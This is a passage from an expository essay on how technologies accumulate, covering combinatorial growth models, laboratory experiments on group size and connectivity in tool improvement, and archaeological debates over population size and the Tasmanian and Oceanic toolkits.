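new items per step. Suppose that *a* = 0.01 and that the process starts with 10 items. The last column of the table comes from a formula that Steel and colleagues derived for a version of the process in which new items arrive at random moments.

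| Items so far | New items expected per unit of time | Average time left until the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 242 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 47 |
| 500 | 144 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.005 |

Getting from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 units of time, four fifths of the total. Getting from 100 to 500 takes about 46, and all later growth takes less than one. Throughout, each new item makes (1 + *a*)ᴹ one percent larger. At first, a new item arrives about once every ten units of time, so this increase has little effect. When 100 items arrive in one unit, the increase compounds 100 times and the rate nearly triples.

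With 10 items, almost all growth comes from modifying single items, but with 1,000, a typical new item combines about ten existing ones. That is a strong assumption about what inventors can manage. Steel and colleagues' simulations allowed combinations of at most four items. At *M* = 1,000, this limit would reduce the expected number of new items from 21,000 to about 640, but the curve still turns sharply upwards.

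Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) introduced the equation in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* and used it to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their view, people have modified and combined tools in the same way since the first composite tools about 300,000 years ago, and we should expect this process to produce a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. They combined the equation with a standard model of economic output and chose values that roughly reproduce world output from AD 1 to 2015.

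That is weak support, since many curves have this shape and the researchers could adjust several values. Their fits also start with only 50 or 88 kinds of goods in the whole world in AD 1. Steel and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, suggest that Mesopotamia had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools 3,000 years earlier. A broader definition of a "good" could reduce the difference, but then it isn't clear what the equation's numbers refer to.

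### When the number of technologies becomes infinite

In the version with random arrival times, the number of items reaches infinity at a definite moment. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé et al., 2014) works out when this happens in a related model. Suppose each invention combines *k* earlier ones and all earlier inventions are equally usable. The rate of invention is then proportional to *N*ᵏ, where *N* is the number of inventions so far. With *k* = 1, growth is exponential and each doubling takes equally long. With *k* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

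Old inventions do go out of use, however. Solé and colleagues first let usefulness fade slowly, in proportion to (number of later inventions)^−*γ*. If *γ* is 0.5, an invention with 10,000 successors is a tenth as likely to be used as one with 100. The rate of invention is then proportional to *N* raised to the power *k*(1 − *γ*), and the number of inventions becomes infinite in finite time if that power is greater than 1, meaning

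*k* > 1 / (1 − *γ*)

For inventions that combine two earlier ones, this requires *γ* to be below 0.5. Growth is exponential at 0.5 and slower above it.

If usefulness instead fades exponentially, old inventions effectively drop out and there is no blow-up. Growth accelerates at first, but the usable stock eventually settles at a roughly constant size, made up of recent inventions, and new ones arrive at a constant rate. The early part of this curve looks much like the start of an explosion, so one can't tell from a period of acceleration which kind of ageing is at work. The result depends on measuring age by the number of later inventions. If technologies stayed useful for a fixed number of years, faster invention would enlarge the usable stock, and an explosion could still occur.

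Losing technologies at a constant rate does not moderate growth in the same way. When Steel and colleagues gave each item about a 1 percent chance of disappearing per unit of time, seven of ten runs exploded and the other three lost all their items. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) found a critical rate of loss above which the stock of technologies dies out and below which it explodes. In one example, the stock exploded after 85 steps without losses and after 686 steps with losses at 99.98 percent of the critical rate.

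These models reach literal infinity because they treat time as continuous. If the process moves in separate steps, each step adds a finite number of items, although that number becomes absurdly large. Cortês and colleagues start with two items and let every combination of two or more succeed. The total goes to 3, 7, 127 and then a number with 39 digits. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, make the same point and warn against reading dates off curves that rise to infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Solé and colleagues got 2027 for US patents using data from 1980 onwards, but patents in the earlier data grew too slowly to imply any such date.

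A more basic problem is that somebody has to try the combinations. A hundred items can be combined in about 10^30 ways, and in the equation a fixed share of each kind succeeds at every step, however many there are. If inventors could test only a fixed number of combinations per step, and a fixed share of those worked, growth would be linear. Cortês and colleagues mention a limit set by the number of inventors but leave it for future work. Bellina and colleagues say their models include no limits on resources. The explosion therefore depends on inventors' capacity to test combinations growing about as fast as the number of combinations.

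Evidence from real searches suggests that the success rate per attempt falls as attempts accumulate. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, examined 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks and Formula 1. New records came in bursts separated by long gaps, much as in Arthur and Polak's runs, and the number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts. Yin and Wang count better results on fixed tasks rather than new kinds of technology, so their study does not directly test the growth equation. They also measure progress by attempts, so progress per year could still speed up if the number of attempts per year grew fast enough.

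### Where the people went

The growth equation does not include people, and Koppl and colleagues conclude from this that the Industrial Revolution needed no special culture or institutions. They argue that even a very low *P* eventually leads to a takeoff. They accept that rulers who seize inventors' goods reduce *P*, but hold that this only changes the details.

The economist Arthur Diamond objects in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026) that the success rates depend on inventors' persistence, funding, patents and the rule of law, and that fixing them in advance leaves human choices out of the explanation. Bad enough institutions could reduce the rates to zero. Diamond adds that the equation cannot explain why the Industrial Revolution began in England. Koppl and colleagues would not count that as a failure, since they regard the location as largely accidental.

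Diamond's main point is right. In the version of Steel and colleagues without losses, the average wait is proportional to 1/*P*, so if *P* had been half as large throughout, a takeoff that came after 300,000 years would have come after 600,000. Institutions can therefore make an enormous difference to when a takeoff happens, even if one is certain to happen eventually. It is certain only if people don't lose too much of what they know, and three of ten runs with losses ended with nothing.

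The constants therefore include much of what the social claim is about. *P* depends on how many people are searching and how well they can test what they make, and the rate of loss depends partly on how well each generation teaches the next. Henrich's model has the opposite gap. Its learners copy one another imperfectly, but they learn only a single skill, so there is nothing to combine. Some models include both copying and combination. Lewis and Laland model the transmission and loss of cultural traits alongside invention, modification and combination. *Is the cultural evolution of technology cumulative or combinatorial?* (Winters, 2020) models agents who modify, combine and pass on technologies.

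Arthur and Polak's program also avoided difficulties that real inventors face. Its stock of parts was perfect, so a circuit that worked once worked every time, whereas the laser builders Collins interviewed could not reproduce a working device from its published description. The program could test circuits exactly and easily, but Cornish engineers needed a monthly publication, and someone they trusted to take the measurements, to find out which engine was best. When the program found a better circuit, it replaced the old one everywhere at once, while engineers had to persuade mine owners to buy a better engine.

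The simulation shows that a store of parts, a search and a test can produce cumulative improvement without a population of interacting minds. This counts against the strictest form of the social claim, that a single system could never do it. But two people who already knew what adders were for chose the needs the program had to meet. A machine working alone would have to find its own intermediate goals. It would also often have to build things and wait to see whether they worked, except in fields such as logic and software.

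## Laboratory experiments on how groups improve tools

Researchers study how real people build on each other's work by giving volunteers something to improve, such as a paper plane or a drawing of a fishing net, and controlling who can learn from whom. Unlike simulated inventors, volunteers can misunderstand a design or forget how they made it.

These experiments mostly use two designs. In a transmission chain, each participant works on the task for a while, then passes the finished object, a record of what worked or written advice to the next participant, who represents the next generation. In the other design, a fixed group works on one task over several rounds, and its members can see some of each other's results. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, a review of these methods, calls this a closed group. This design lets researchers compare groups that differ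 in size or in how their members are connected.

### Children, chimpanzees and a puzzle box

*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) compared children with chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Each group received a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door revealed a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the animals, and stickers of increasing size for the children.

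Eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, 35 children in all, had two and a half hours with the box, and 15 children reached the last stage. Four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, had 30 hours per group. One chimpanzee reached the last stage and four others reached the second. In four more groups, the researchers trained one female to open all three stages and let the others watch her, but this helped little. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none the third.

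Dean and colleagues also recorded how group members treated each other. They counted 23 instances in which a child instructed another, for example by telling them which button to push, and 215 in which a child gave away a sticker. They saw neither teaching nor gifts of food among the animals. Children who received help generally got further:

| Last stage reached | Children | Received instruction | Mostly copied others' actions | Received gifts | Had no such support |
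|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| First | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

These are correlations, but Dean and colleagues argue that a child's own ability can't easily explain them, because someone else does the teaching or giving. This argument works well for instruction but less well for gifts, since a child could receive a sticker only if someone in the group had already opened the box. Receiving gifts may therefore partly reflect being in a group with a good solver.

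The results also don't show that chimpanzees completely lack cumulative culture. Discussing them in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the researcher Horner pointed out that chimpanzees can imitate and thought they might just be slower to invent and to learn from each other. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) supports part of this view with an experiment in which chimpanzees learned from others a skill they had failed to invent themselves.

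Chimpanzees may be less willing to give up a method that already works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* reports that most chimpanzees who saw a better way to open a box kept using their old one. Most switched only after the researchers made the old method much less efficient. Dean and colleagues had looked for this conservatism and found no sign of it, so the evidence is mixed. Children seem more flexible. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022), most three- to five-year-olds who had been taught an inefficient method switched after seeing a better one.

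How closely people need to copy seems to depend on what they are making. Wasielewski had groups build weight-bearing devices from reed and clay, and found that the devices kept improving in groups that could watch others building, but not in groups that saw only the finished devices. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, an experiment on basket making, teaching was useful but not necessary. Derex suggests that rough copying is enough for simple tools whose design shows how to make them, unlike the lasers that Collins studied.

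### Larger groups

Henrich's model predicts that larger groups maintain and improve skills better. Derex and three colleagues tested this in 2013 with 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students first watched videos showing how to draw a virtual arrowhead and fishing net (Yong, 2013, *Bigger groups mean complex cultures*). Nets could earn more points but were harder to draw. In each of 15 rounds, each student drew one of the two, and a program scored it. Students could then see how the rest of their group had done and watch the steps behind one design of their choice.

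Most attempts to copy a tool produced a worse one, as the model assumes. But the larger groups usually contained a few players who matched or improved on the original, and the others could then copy those players. These groups kept the nets as good and improved the arrowheads. In the smaller groups, the arrowheads never improved and the nets became simpler.

Groups of 8 and 16 did about equally well, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Under Henrich's formula, going from 8 learners to 16 should help as much as going from 2 to 4, so the benefit of larger groups leveled off sooner than predicted. The game may have left the best groups little room to improve.

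Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. They argued that more of the large groups had given up nets than would be expected if people in large groups behaved like people in small ones.

*Derex et al. reply* (2014) answered with a different calculation. It estimated that a single player had an 80 percent chance of drawing an arrowhead in the last round. If *n* players choose independently, the chance that they all draw arrowheads is 0.8ⁿ, which is 64 percent for a pair, 41 percent for a group of four, 17 percent for eight and 3 percent for sixteen. At the end of the experiment, eight pairs, five groups of four, two groups of eight and one group of sixteen were making only arrowheads. These counts do not differ significantly from the predicted ones.

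A large group can therefore preserve a difficult skill even if its members are no better at it than anyone else. Derex counts this as support for the group-size hypothesis, and it is the main effect the theory predicts. But it is a modest kind of collective intelligence, because each extra player mainly adds another chance of success, like the extra agents in Suyama and Sato's simulation. Players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

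A larger group can also make learning harder. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 543 people folded paper planes over eight generations. Each person first inspected planes from one, two or four people in the previous generation. People who saw more planes had better ones to copy, but their own planes improved less. Between the first and last generations, the average flight grew by 1.21 metres when people learned from one plane and by 0.22 metres when they learned from two, but fell by 0.23 metres when they learned from four.

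The participants tended to copy the planes that flew further. But the more planes they saw, the less closely their own resembled any of them. Fay and colleagues suspect that participants couldn't keep several designs in mind at once. Participants had to look at all the planes, whereas Derex's students could see the scores and study a single design. The plane experiment shows how much Henrich's model depends on learners being able to pick out the best person to copy.

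Fay and colleagues also had some people fold eight planes each without seeing anyone else's. Their planes improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as in the chains where people learned from one plane. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a person working alone got eight attempts and a person in a chain got one. Still, on a task this simple, one person with enough time could make about as much progress as a whole chain.

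In their 2020 review, *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, Derex and Mesoudi counted five experiments by four research teams in which larger groups did better, and a couple of exceptions. One of the five is Kempe and Mesoudi's *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, in which 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles. Another used knot-tying and image editing. Derex and Mesoudi point out that most of these experiments let people combine what they learned from several others, while each learner in Henrich's model copies one person. With a jigsaw, for instance, people can pool the parts that each has completed. So the experiments support the claim that larger groups do better, but they are weaker evidence for Henrich's explanation of why.

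### Partly separated groups

The laser laboratories did not show whether people do better in separate groups or in a single one. Derex and Boyd tested this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016) by changing the connections between people while keeping their number the same. They recruited 144 students, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, and put them in groups of six to develop a virtual remedy for a virus.

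Each player had 72 tries at mixing three ingredients. Two of the initial mixtures unlocked new ingredients, which Derex and Boyd called A1 and B1. Good mixtures containing A1 led to A2 and then A3, and B1 led to B2 and B3 in the same way. A player had to combine A3 with B3 to get any further.

In half of the groups, each player could see the other five members' remedies after every try. In the other half, the six players worked in three pairs. They saw only their partner's remedies until halfway through the game, when players began to visit other pairs occasionally.

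| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered A3 | 50% | 92% |
| Discovered B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Discovered both | 0% | 58% |

Every group that discovered both ingredients went on to combine them. The fully connected groups were ahead early on because a good remedy spread quickly. But once everyone had adopted it, switching to the other path meant scoring lower for a while, so members had little reason to switch. These groups found their best remedy after only 35 tries on average. The separated pairs were more likely to follow different paths, so visitors had something new to bring. In two of the partly connected groups, however, the pairs started on different paths but all moved to the more rewarding one after a visit.

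The design of the game strongly favoured this result. Players could advance beyond a certain point only by combining the two paths, and copying another player's remedy took no skill. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, better-connected groups did better at a difficult search. Participants looked for the best spot on a map and could jump to any point at any time, so a group that settled on a poor spot could easily leave it. Derex and Boyd reasonably reply that technology is different, because people can't make some inventions until they have made others.

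They also accept that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory would lose skills, so they expect some intermediate level of connection to work best. Derex and Mesoudi add that the best level may depend on the skill. People may need many demonstrations to learn something difficult, and an occasional visitor can't provide them.

### A wheel that got faster

In these experiments, people could copy a good design without knowing why it was good. In 2019 Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on whether a technology can improve without its makers understanding it any better. They used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track, and participants could slide a weight along each of its four spokes. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and an uneven arrangement can give it a better start.

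Students in Lille worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries at making the wheel faster, and received the settings and speeds from the previous person's last two tries. Part of their pay depended on how well the next person did. Afterwards, they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

The average speed on the final try rose from about 124 metres an hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 percent of the gap. The average test score was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

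In another 14 chains, each person also wrote a theory of the wheel for the next person to read, but the wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both relevant factors, while 32 received one that covered a single factor and 18 received an irrelevant one. People who read that the weights should be close to the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on test questions about that factor and worse on questions about uneven weights. Those who inherited a theory about uneven weights showed the opposite pattern.

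This seems to have happened because a theory limited what people tried. Among participants who had inherited no theory, those who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their understanding. The gains and losses from inheriting a theory roughly cancelled out with two factors, but a confident theory about one factor out of twenty could do more harm. A shared explanation can reduce the variety of what a group tries, as dense connections can.

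### Objections to the wheel experiment

*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by François Osiurak's team in Lyon, argues that the test was at fault. For each pair of wheels, participants could answer "no difference", which was always wrong. They might have expected each of the three answers to be right about a third of the time. Someone who chose "no difference" for a third of the questions for that reason could score at most 6.7, even with perfect understanding. That would make an improvement harder to detect, but wouldn't hide it completely.

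The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. This time, understanding improved along with speed. But that doesn't show that the wheel's improvement depended on understanding, because people probably learn something about a wheel by adjusting it. In the Lyon data, people who used the wheel without inheriting anything also understood it better than people who never used it.

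*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg. This version also removed the "no difference" option, yet test scores rose only slightly, so that option probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Test scores were unrelated to the speed of people's wheels. But the quality of people's written theories rose over the first four generations, and those with better theories tended to have faster wheels.

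Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. This is a serious problem for the claim that understanding stayed the same. But the written theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding, because each person had read the previous person's theory and could repeat its good parts. Theories got worse in the fifth generation, which the researchers attribute to low motivation, since those participants knew nobody would read what they wrote.

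Osiurak and his colleague Emanuelle Reynaud made a broader argument that reasoning about physical objects drives cumulative culture. Derex and Boyd replied that they had never claimed that reasoning plays no role, only that a technology can improve without a matching improvement in people's understanding. They also objected that Osiurak and Reynaud overlooked how much time and energy a person would need to acquire the same skills alone. The 2019 experiment supports Derex and Boyd's more limited position. Its participants often placed the weights in the region where the best designs were, rather than at random, so they had useful intuitions from the start.

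People can also use reasoning to make up for what they fail to copy. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, a later experiment from Osiurak's group, performance improved over the generations even when participants received partial or degraded information.

Understanding may matter more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this argument with the example of someone who has learned a technique but can no longer get the original materials. They have a better chance of adapting the technique if they know why it worked. The Lille experiment did not test this, because the track and the wheel stayed the same throughout. In 2026, Derex still considered it an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

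The Lille experiment also didn't include people who made all 25 tries alone, so it shows that improvement can pass along a chain, but not that five people were needed for it.

### What the tasks leave out

Participants in these experiments had minutes or hours to learn skills that were often new to them, and they usually received an accurate score immediately. Cornish mine owners waited for a monthly report, and extreme ultraviolet lithography took more than thirty years to reach volume production. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that when people can't easily tell whether something works, they may need to see several others using it before they adopt it. In that case, dense connections could be more useful than they were in the remedy game.

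Högberg and colleagues doubt that such tasks reveal much about prehistoric technology. Their participants chose the wheel's settings on a computer, and some were surprised to discover that they were adjusting the physical wheel in front of them. Hunters who make and use bows handle their materials for years, and their food depends on the result. These differences are a good reason not to treat a chain of students as a small version of human history, but they do less to weaken narrower findings, such as that people copy less accurately when they have to study more designs.

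Most of these tasks have a best possible solution, a limit that better equipment wouldn't remove. A sheet of paper can be folded in only a limited number of ways, and the Lille team could state the wheel's top speed. Derex notes that adding materials doesn't necessarily help. In one experiment, children built towers from sticks and plasticine. Giving them rice as well would make many more towers possible but no taller ones, because the rice wouldn't let them use any physical effect that could help.

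Nearly all of the evidence therefore concerns Type I accumulation, the refining of existing devices. The remedy game comes closest to an exception, because new ingredients let players make mixtures they could not have made before. But Derex and Boyd decided in advance what each ingredient would do, so no player had to notice an effect that nobody knew about and find a use for it, as the developers of the transistor did.

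## Population size and tools in the archaeological and ethnographic record

Small groups in the laboratory can lose a skill within a single session. Archaeologists and anthropologists have asked whether societies lose skills in the same way over thousands of years, and whether societies with more people have better tools. Joseph Henrich built his model of imperfect copying to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had an unusually simple toolkit. The experiments on group size later tested that model.

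### Where the threshold comes from

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) derives the size a group needs from the typical shortfall in copying (*α*) and the spread of the results (*β*). On average, the most skilled of *N* people exceeds the group's mean skill by *β* ln *N*.

The most common result of copying that person is worse than the original by *α*. But the Gumbel curve has a longer upper tail, so the average result is 0.577*β* better than the most common one.

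The group's average skill therefore rises only if *β* ln *N* + 0.577*β* is larger than *α*, which requires

*N* > exp(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

Suppose the typical shortfall is seven times the spread, so *α*/*β* = 7. The threshold is then exp(6.423), or about 616 learners. With 1,000 learners, the average skill would rise by about 0.5*β* per generation, and with 300 it would fall by about 0.7*β*. The threshold rises to about 1,670 learners at a ratio of 8 and about 4,550 at a ratio of 9.

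A shrinking population should therefore lose its hardest skills first. If the number of learners drops from 4,000 to 1,000, the highest ratio they can sustain falls from about 8.9 to 7.5. Skills with ratios between those values decay, while easier ones keep improving, but more slowly.

### What the Tasmanians lost

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, probably on foot from Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas covered the land bridge and left the islanders about 200 kilometres from the mainland. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

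Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 potential learners for a given skill. He starts from a population of 4,000, assumes that men and women learned different skills, and leaves out children and older people. By the formula, 800 learners could sustain a ratio of up to about 7.3. The separation cut Tasmanians off from everyone on the mainland they might have learned from.

The evidence that Tasmanians lost tools is much better for bone tools than for boomerangs and spear-throwers. They made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Henrich says only that the Tasmanians had lost boomerangs and spear-throwers or never developed them. Their stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools declined, which the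 model allows for easier skills.

Fish bones also disappear from the record by about 3,800 years ago, and later Tasmanians refused the fish that Europeans offered them. The archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that the earlier fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. If so, Tasmanians had never fished and did not lose the skill, but this doesn't explain why seal bones continue after the fish bones stop.

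Other archaeologists have argued that the Tasmanians gave up things they didn't need. Grease and ochre on the skin might have kept out the cold better than clothing, and seals might have been a better source of food than fish. Henrich answers by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is further from the equator and just as windy. People there also hunted seals and greased their skins, but they had bows, nets, barbed fishing spears, sewn clothes and good canoes. This is a strong reply to the argument from climate, but weaker support for the model. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they also had contact with larger groups to the north, so the comparison can't show whether population size or contact mattered.

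Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that copying errors don't explain which tools the Tasmanians abandoned. In their view, bone points are the only kind of artefact that we know Tasmanians stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder. Copying errors should have eliminated those harder skills first.

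Henrich's original paper contains a possible answer. Some of the bone tools were probably for making warm clothing, so people who could no longer make the clothing would have had no use for the tools. This is plausible, but nobody has found the clothing. Nobody has measured *α* and *β* for a Tasmanian skill either, so a defender of the model can always suppose that a lost skill was difficult enough for the model to predict its loss. Tasmania is good evidence that an isolated society can go without useful tools for thousands of years, but much weaker evidence about why.

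Other populations also appear to have lost technologies. The ancestors of the Torres Islanders, in the far north of Vanuatu, surely arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century the islanders had only bamboo craft too flimsy to leave the island group, even though they had not run out of wood. Henrich accepts that the record of this case is too sparse to support any particular model over others.

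### Fishing tools on Pacific islands

A single island can't show whether population size generally matters, so in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten societies in Oceania. They chose islands because the sea limits contact, which makes it easier to tell who could have learned from whom. From ethnographic records, they listed the tools each society used to fish and gather seafood around the time of early European contact, and counted each tool's working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16.

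| Society | Population | Contact with others | Kinds of tools | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | high | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | high | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | high | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | high | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | low | 28 | 6.6 |
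| Tonga | 17,500 | high | 55 | 5.4 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 | 6.6 |

Larger societies had significantly more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts. A simple fit to these figures suggests that a society with ten times as many people had a little less than twice as many kinds of tools. The pattern holds without Hawaii, by far the largest society.

Contact may have mattered as well. Yap had nearly twice as many kinds of tools as Santa Cruz with only a third more people, and Chuuk had more than Manus with fewer people. But the Trobriand Islanders were also well connected and had only 19 kinds, and ten societies are too few to separate the effects of contact and population size with confidence.

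The comparison also does not show whether large populations or better tools came first. Better fishing tools can feed more people, so Hawaii's tools may be part of the reason it had 275,000 inhabitants.

Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same pattern in a larger sample of 40 farming and herding societies on several continents. They counted all the tools people used to get food, including tools for irrigation and for keeping birds off crops. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the total number of parts. It was also the only significant factor once they allowed for rainfall and temperature.

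### Hunter-gatherers and the risk of hunger

Mark Collard and co-authors had found no such effect in an earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups from around the world. In that study, the only significant predictors were two measures of how likely food was to run short, one based on temperature and the other on plant growth. In *Risk, mobility or population size?* (2013), Collard, Buchanan and colleagues then looked at hunter-gatherers in western North America around the time of contact with Europeans. *Tool use as adaptation*, an overview of that research, describes the result as further evidence for risk as the explanation.

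The argument is that people have more reason to make specialised and elaborate tools when a failed hunt could mean starvation than when they have plenty of other food.

The Arctic is the hardest case for explaining technology by population size. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* points out that the Polar Inuit and the Angmaksalik Inuit of Greenland had complex equipment with only a few hundred people each to learn from. This does not strictly contradict the formula, since 300 learners can sustain any skill with a ratio below about 6.3, and nobody has measured the ratio for a harpoon. But if a few hundred people could maintain such equipment, population size alone can't explain why the Tasmanians, who had more learners, had nothing like it.

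A defender of the model could reply that the Inuit groups had inherited their tools from larger populations and hadn't been isolated long enough to lose them. That is possible, but then the length of isolation would matter as much as the number of people.

Collard and colleagues suggest three explanations for the difference between farmers and hunter-gatherers. Risk may matter more to people who depend on wild food. Hunter-gatherers may have stronger customs of sharing information, which would make up for small numbers. Or population may matter only above a certain size, since many of the farming societies were much larger than the largest hunter-gatherer group in the earlier sample, which had about 12,000 people.

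### Whom to count

According to Vaesen and colleagues, eight studies had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation by 2016. Two of them, the Pacific comparison and the comparison of farmers and herders, supported population size, and the other six did not. More recently, *Expanding the causal menu* cites a similar count, in which more than two thirds of tests went against population size.

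Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that the count is misleading because several of the negative studies used the same or very similar data, and one contained no test. They also listed eight supportive studies that the critics had left out, on subjects including languages, cities and apes. These broaden the evidence, but a study of patents in cities or vocabulary in Polynesia does little to explain why a group of foragers has few tools.

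Their more important objection is that the negative studies counted the wrong people. In the model, *N* is the number of people a learner can learn from, and a census of one community may be a poor measure of that. Collard's North American sample treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and met for yearly rituals. Further west, groups traded so much that several shared a shell currency. Treating such communities as separate populations is like looking for a link between the size of American cities and the number of kinds of tools in their shops.

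The census figures were also doubtful. For 15 Californian groups, Henrich and colleagues compared the source that Collard used with an older review by the anthropologist Martin Baumhoff. The two sources agreed on only one group. For the Yokuts of the northern foothills, one gave 360 people and the other 3,900. Errors of this size would hide even a fairly strong effect.

Collard and colleagues had already rejected the argument about contact because their study of farmers also used raw population figures and did find an effect. A convincing reply is that many of the farming groups were whole peoples with their own language and territory, and several lived on islands, so a census came closer to counting the people who learned from one another.

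But if this objection is right, and the hunter-gatherer studies measured *N* too poorly to count against the theory, they could not have supported it either. The question would then remain open for hunter-gatherers until someone measures who learns from whom.

The same difficulty affects claims about the deeper past. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used a similar model to explain why complex tools and art appeared in some parts of the world long before others. They estimated ancient population densities from genetic data and found that these roughly matched the timing. Vaesen and colleagues point to newer genetic estimates under which complex tools and art appeared in Africa while populations were shrinking, and in Europe when the population was at its lowest. Because the choice of estimates can reverse the result, the match is not strong evidence for either side.

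### How people choose whom to copy

Vaesen and his co-authors also dispute the assumption that learners copy the most skilled person. Studies of small societies suggest that children mostly learn from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies only a parent, or only the most common behaviour, larger populations are no more skilled than smaller ones.

Henrich and colleagues answer that people learn in two stages. Children start by learning from their parents and later switch if they meet someone clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers they had learned most skills from a parent, but the same study reported that young men learned to hunt elephants from great hunters. In a larger population, a learner is more likely to meet someone worth switching to.

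Henrich's 2004 paper includes a version of this in which learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. The change in skill per generation is then *p* times as large, but the threshold stays the same. This generously assumes that learning from parents involves no average loss of skill. If as much skill is lost that way as in learning from anyone else, then roughly only the learners who copy the best person count towards the threshold. With *p* at one half and *α*/*β* at 7, a population would need about 1,230 learners instead of 616. More people would still help, so the criticism is decisive only against a society in which almost everyone learns only from their parents.

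In one field study, the anthropologist Adrian Bell tried to measure the model's quantities among women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. Their skills followed the Gumbel curve, and his estimates of *α* and *β* suggested that the skill could decay if the teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had already lost this technique once, after European contact, and were reconstructing it from a worn museum specimen. The study shows that such losses are realistic, although it covers only one craft.

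Researchers also disagree about what makes a tool complex. Henrich's model is about skills that are hard to copy, whereas the field studies count a tool's parts. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead defines complexity by how much the parts depend on one another, and finds that population size then matters much less. Henrich and colleagues respond that when every part depends on most of the others, even a tiny copying error gives an essentially random result, so a population of any size would be unable to improve the tool gradually.

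### Networks of small groups

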